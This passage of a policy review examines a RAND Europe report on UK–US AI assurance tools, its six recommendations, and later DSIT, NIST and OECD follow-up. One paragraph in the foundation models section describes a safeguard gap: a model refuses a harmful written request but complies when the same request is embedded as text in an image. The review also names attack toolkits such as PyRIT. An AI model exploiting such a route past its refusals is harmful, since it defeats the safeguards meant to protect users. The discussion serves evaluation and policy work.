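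The paper details one trial, in which delivery managers at the IT company Kainos used cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation. Researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards and said they prompted useful questions, including whether AI was the right choice at all. They also mentioned the extra time and uncertainty about how clients would react. The trial is better than a short laboratory test because the managers used the cards in real projects. But RAi UK describes no comparison with teams that worked without them, so it is unclear whether the cards led to better systems.

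### Foundation models

Three interviewees told the RAND team that multimodal foundation models had made the work harder. These are large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of material, such as text and images. Tools existed for text generation and for image recognition, but two interviewees said that combining such abilities made a model's behaviour much more complex. For example, a model might pass separate tests of text and images by refusing a harmful written request and identifying ordinary photographs correctly, yet comply when the same request appears as text inside a photograph.

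Interviewee 5 added that newer models quickly overtake existing ones, so a slow evaluation may be useless by the time it is finished. They suggested general frameworks that evaluators could apply to any model. The report's example of guidance in this area is from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that planned to tailor good practices to each model and how its developer released it, and to update them as capabilities grew.

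The warning about speed applied to one of the report's own examples, Microsoft's Counterfit, which was released in 2021. In February 2024, a month after the RAND team stopped collecting tools and three months before the report came out, Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, a new toolkit for attacking generative AI systems. The company said Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, because the underlying principles and the possible lines of attack had changed. Participants in the 2025 workshop also said that toolkits can quickly become outdated. One university-led team had written a guide to transparency rules for small companies but lacked the capacity to keep it up to date.

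Developers have kept producing tools for newer systems. In August 2026 the OECD Catalogue added an American toolkit for generative and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The toolkit combines testing, deliberate attacks and human review into a procedure for deciding whether to release a system. This procedure may last longer than a test written for one kind of model, but the tests inside it will still need replacing. Counterfit was also supposed to work with any model, but generative AI made it outdated within three years.

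## The six recommendations and what followed

Gunashekar and colleagues end the report by proposing six actions for policymakers, which RAND also lists on its project page. For each action, they name organisations that could take part. The table leaves out DSIT because they name it for all six.

| Action | Other British bodies | American bodies | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Track the tools | techUK, AI Standards Hub | NIST | OECD |
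| 2. Record and share lessons | AI Standards Hub, Government Office for Science | NIST, AI Safety Institute | OECD |
| 3. Promote a common vocabulary | Foreign Office, British Standards Institution | NIST, American National Standards Institute | European Commission |
| 4. Assess the tools | British Embassy in Washington, Evaluation Task Force | NIST, AI Safety Institute | – |
| 5. Build coalitions and promote interoperable tools | Foreign Office | NIST, AI Safety Institute | OECD, European Commission, UN |
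| 6. Share data and computing power | AI Research Resource, UK Research and Innovation | National AI Research Resource, National Science Foundation, national laboratories | – |

Some later British policies look a lot like these proposals. The closest match is DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024, six months after the RAND report. In it, DSIT promised an online platform for assurance tools, a guide to terminology and a plan for the independent assurance industry.

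DSIT does not mention the RAND study there and relies on its own research, including an economic analysis and a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Its officials had probably read the study they helped commission, but they were already doing some of what it recommended, so a match between a proposal and a later policy is weak evidence that the proposal led to the policy.

### Tracking tools and sharing lessons

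Action 1 is for the UK to keep tracking tools, because a list compiled in January 2024 soon goes out of date. RAND Europe suggested that British and American officials work with the OECD team behind the Catalogue to learn more about their own countries' tools and to automate data collection. It also suggested that DSIT stay in touch with universities and with the AI Standards Hub, a joint project of the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

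This recommendation was sensible and probably cheap to carry out, because the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* already existed and DSIT was already working with the OECD. NIST is also a partner in the Catalogue. Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the Hub was adding standards from its own database, though this may have happened before the RAND report came out.

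The OECD was still accepting new tools for its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in August 2026. It asks organisations to update their entries twice a year and removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years. This should remove abandoned projects, but it could also remove a finished tool that still works, and it will not remove a bad tool whose developer keeps the entry current. The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools.

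Action 2 is meant to stop small companies and charities from reinventing tools that others have already built. The authors proposed collecting people's experiences with tools, including what had not worked, and publishing them as case studies with practical guidance. They suggested building on the DSIT Portfolio, perhaps jointly with NIST if resources allowed. The two governments could also invite developers to solve particular problems, as Britain had done with its Fairness Innovation Challenge. The idea was realistic, since DSIT and the US government had already run joint prize competitions for privacy technology.

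The Portfolio opened with fourteen case studies. GOV.UK's index page for them, *Document type*, listed 75 in both June and November 2026. Readers can filter the case studies on the Portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, by sector, principle and type of technique, but not by whether the technique worked. A company that volunteers a case study has little reason to describe a failure. The search page lists only DSIT as the responsible organisation, so the joint version with NIST does not seem to have happened.

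DSIT does not endorse the techniques in the Portfolio either, and it refers readers who want more tools to the OECD Catalogue. A reader can therefore consult both official collections without learning which tools work.

The AI Assurance Platform was supposed to make this easier by putting tools, services and guidance in one place. Computer Weekly reported that the platform launched on 6 November 2024, but that day DSIT wrote only that it was "seeking to develop" it. The platform does not appear to have opened as a separate service.

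The first new resource planned for it was AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire that companies can use to check how they manage AI. According to DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a consultation on the draft received 65 responses, and the government published its reply in February 2026, fifteen months after releasing the draft.

### A common vocabulary

Two interviewees told the RAND team that people in the UK, the US and elsewhere use basic terms inconsistently. Gunashekar and colleagues illustrate this with the definitions of fairness in their four frameworks:

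- **UK white paper:** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The people involved should consider definitions that suit the system's use and the law.
- **NIST:** Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, which developers address by dealing with harmful bias and discrimination.
- **European Commission:** Fairness has a substantive part, which covers the just distribution of benefits and costs as well as freedom from unfair bias. It also has a procedural part, which is that people can contest decisions and seek redress.
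- **OECD:** Those who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and labour rights. They should have safeguards, such as the capacity for humans to decide.

Because of these differences, a system can pass a test for bias and still be unfair under another definition. If most landlords in a city used the same AI system to set rents, and it raised them equally for everyone, the result could be an unfair market outcome under the British definition. A test for harmful bias, NIST's main concern here, would not detect this. A hiring system that selects men and women at the same rate might also pass a bias test, but it would fail the procedural part of the Commission's definition if rejected applicants could not appeal.

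Action 3 is to promote consistent use of a common vocabulary. The authors suggested that the UK join, or borrow from, a project in which the US and the EU had agreed on definitions of 65 terms. NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* explains that American and European experts refined and expanded that list after a public call for input. NIST's *Glossary* is another possible starting point, though NIST released it as a beta and promised a final version.

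In a footnote, Gunashekar and colleagues concede that countries may not need to agree on how to achieve trustworthy AI. They write that translating and mapping each country's terms could be more valuable, provided that each side understands the other's approach. This suggestion fits the fairness example better than the main proposal does. A shared glossary would not settle whether high rents are a question of fairness, because the four bodies mean different things by the word. From a map, a British company could at least learn that an American fairness report may not cover market outcomes.

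DSIT chose the mapping approach in November 2024, when it announced a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI that would define terms from different countries and show how they relate. It considered a single standard language unlikely in the near future. DSIT had already started work with NIST and NPL, and hoped the tool would eventually become a global reference.

DSIT's research also found differences between industries, which RAND's report had largely left out. People working on self-driving vehicles tended to talk about "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, people in recruitment about "ethical" AI, and people in finance about risk management. In the survey, 31% cited the lack of international standard terms as a barrier, and 25% cited the lack of British ones. A tool that translated only between British and American terms would therefore miss much of the problem.

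DSIT does not appear to have published the Terminology Tool before it closed.

### Assessing the tools

Action 4 addresses the lack of evidence that the tools work. The authors thought that formally assessing every tool might take too many resources, so they proposed that the UK and the US assess and compare subsets of the tools. They also wanted developers to publish more about their own pre-release tests and to take part in assessments after release, with longer-term follow-up studies.

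The authors do not describe what such an assessment would look like. Researchers could, for example, give several bias toolkits the same recruitment data with a known bias and record which toolkits detect it. A year later, they could check whether companies using the better toolkits had made fairer hiring decisions. The authors would also accept informal assessment based on user feedback. This would be much cheaper, but it would mostly show whether people like a tool, which researchers have already studied more than effectiveness.

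The British government accepted in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of assurance products and services was unclear. It cited the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure as evidence that some tools do not reduce risk, although this is not a failure rate. It considered raising quality by certifying the people who do the work, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms.

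DSIT decided to start with people because it thought the market was not ready for the other two. Standards for AI assurance are still developing, so certifying a process now could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. Certification can also be slow. DSIT cited a survey which found that approval under an international scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average.

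These are decent reasons, but certifying people does not do what RAND Europe proposed. A well-qualified auditor can still use software that misses a problem, and neither the auditor nor the client will know unless somebody has tested the software.

In its first year, the roadmap led mainly to the creation of an organisation to carry it out. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it for an initial year. The consortium's tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires, and work out what information assurers need from the companies they check. The last task could help with Action 4, since outsiders can hardly assess a tool properly without access to the system it runs on, but the consortium's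 tasks don't include comparing tools.

DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The OECD's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), describes support for research, pilot projects and prototypes, particularly for highly capable AI, and listed the fund as active in July 2026. But the fund seems to be running late, because techUK's programme for a September 2026 event, *One year on* (2026), still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The fund is meant mainly for new methods, so it could add to the list of untested tools unless applicants have to evaluate what they build.

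The Centre for AI Measurement, announced in January 2026 and led by NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, comes closer to Action 4. It is supposed to develop measurements that different assurance providers can use and compare. In June BCS reported that NPL was still establishing the centre, and by September techUK described it as launched.

This groundwork is necessary because people can begin to compare companies' tools only once the companies measure the same thing in the same way. If one company tests an image classifier on clear photographs and another uses blurred ones, a score of 95% means something different in each case. The centre is too new to have shown whether it will do this groundwork.

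### Coalitions and interoperable tools

Interoperability means that people in one country can understand and use a tool, term or assessment from another. Action 5 was for the UK and the US to continue working with international organisations and promote interoperable tools. RAND Europe listed many possible partners, including the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the new AI safety institutes, and suggested learning from transatlantic work on biosecurity and cybersecurity. As the report acknowledges, both countries already took part in these forums to varying degrees, so the proposal seems to have given officials little new to do.

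The best example of an interoperable tool is Inspect, the British institute's open-source software for testing AI models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Evaluators who share software can rerun each other's tests, which is more useful than a joint declaration. Again, nothing connects the adoption of Inspect to the RAND report.

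Cooperation between the two governments has been less steady. Their safety institutes agreed a partnership on 1 April 2024, a month before the report came out, so it cannot have been a result of the report. Gunashekar and colleagues mention the partnership in a footnote as a sign of strong collaboration. The British institute later became the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

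In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI and other technologies that included further cooperation between the institutes. The US suspended talks on the deal that December during a wider trade dispute, and they have only partly resumed.

The relationship faced a more direct test in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked leading AI developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on companies' goodwill. It regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes news of the reversal to the Telegraph and says that President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did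 not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The quick reversal suggests that the partnership still had support in Washington, or at least that few people there wanted to end it. Even so, a single request interrupted the institute's early access to new models. RAND Europe recommended dialogue and more partners, but did not discuss what Britain should do if the US withdrew its cooperation.

Britain has continued to invest in its side of the work. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published that October, ministers announced another £120 million for the institute, partly to develop technical standards. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, RAND's Giambertoni (2026) examined four possible futures for AI and concluded that US–EU work on evaluation, testing and interoperable standards would probably be worthwhile in all of them.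 The analysis did not cover the UK, but much of the reasoning should apply there too.

### Data and computing power

Holdout data is data that a developer keeps out of a model's training so that evaluators can test how the model handles new material. Gunashekar and colleagues warn that such data is becoming scarce because the largest models train on almost everything publicly available.

A hypothetical model can correctly answer 60% of questions that are new to it. An evaluator gives it 200 questions, but it has memorised the answers to 80 of them from its training data. It gets those 80 right, along with 72 of the other 120, and scores 76%. The evaluator cannot tell that memorisation raised the score by 16 percentage points.

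One interviewee suggested that governments hold a lot of unused data that could fill the gap. The authors proposed offering it through a joint cloud service run by the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource, two public programmes that give researchers computing power.

Data stops being holdout data once developers can train on it. The authors' example of progress, a NASA and IBM project to release satellite data, shows the problem. Open release helps people build models of the Earth's surface, but it also lets developers add the data to their next training run. To test models on data, officials would have to keep it private and bring the models to it. DSIT describes privacy technologies that let outsiders learn from confidential data without seeing all of it, which might help.

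The other half of the proposal concerned computing power. Two interviewees told the RAND team that academic and non-profit researchers were being "priced out" of work on large models. A single test on a large model may be affordable, but developing a good testing method means running many versions of it on many models. If only the models' developers can pay for this, they will also produce most of the tests. The RAND team suggested that the two national programmes and the American national laboratories supply the computing power together, and cited a British agreement with Canada as a precedent.

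Both programmes have since developed mostly separately. The National Science Foundation launched the American programme as a pilot in January 2024, and in 2025 began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. In Britain, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol became fully operational in July 2025, and the government plans to expand the national resource twentyfold by 2030. Each programme mainly serves researchers in its own country, and the joint cloud service does not appear to exist.

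More computing power would also solve only part of the researchers' problem. DSIT found that independent assurance providers struggle to get access to developers' models, which they need to build suitable tools. A university with a free supercomputer could study an open model in detail, but would need the company's permission to examine the inside of a closed one.

### Proposals without deadlines

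The authors suggest who might take part in the six actions, but not who should lead them. The actions have no budgets or measures of success, and their timing is given only in phrases such as "in the short term" and "over time". The authors call all six priorities without ranking them. Action 4 probably deserved to come first, because tracking tools and sharing lessons about them would be much more useful if people knew which ones worked.

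Several of the actions are also easy to satisfy. Officials can "continue to partner" or "encourage" assessment by holding a few meetings, and nobody could show that they had ignored the advice.

*Circle of trust* describes the actions as topics for further discussion and debate, and says they were not meant to be definitive or exhaustive. The report adds that spelling out every organisation's role was beyond the study's scope. This is a fair defence on costs, since nobody could have properly costed a transatlantic cloud service in eight weeks.

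A target would have been much easier to add. RAND Europe could have proposed, for instance, that the two governments publish a comparison of ten widely used bias toolkits by the end of 2025. Targets make delays easy to see. In the British roadmap, DSIT wrote that its fund would open in spring 2026, so anyone can tell that it was late.
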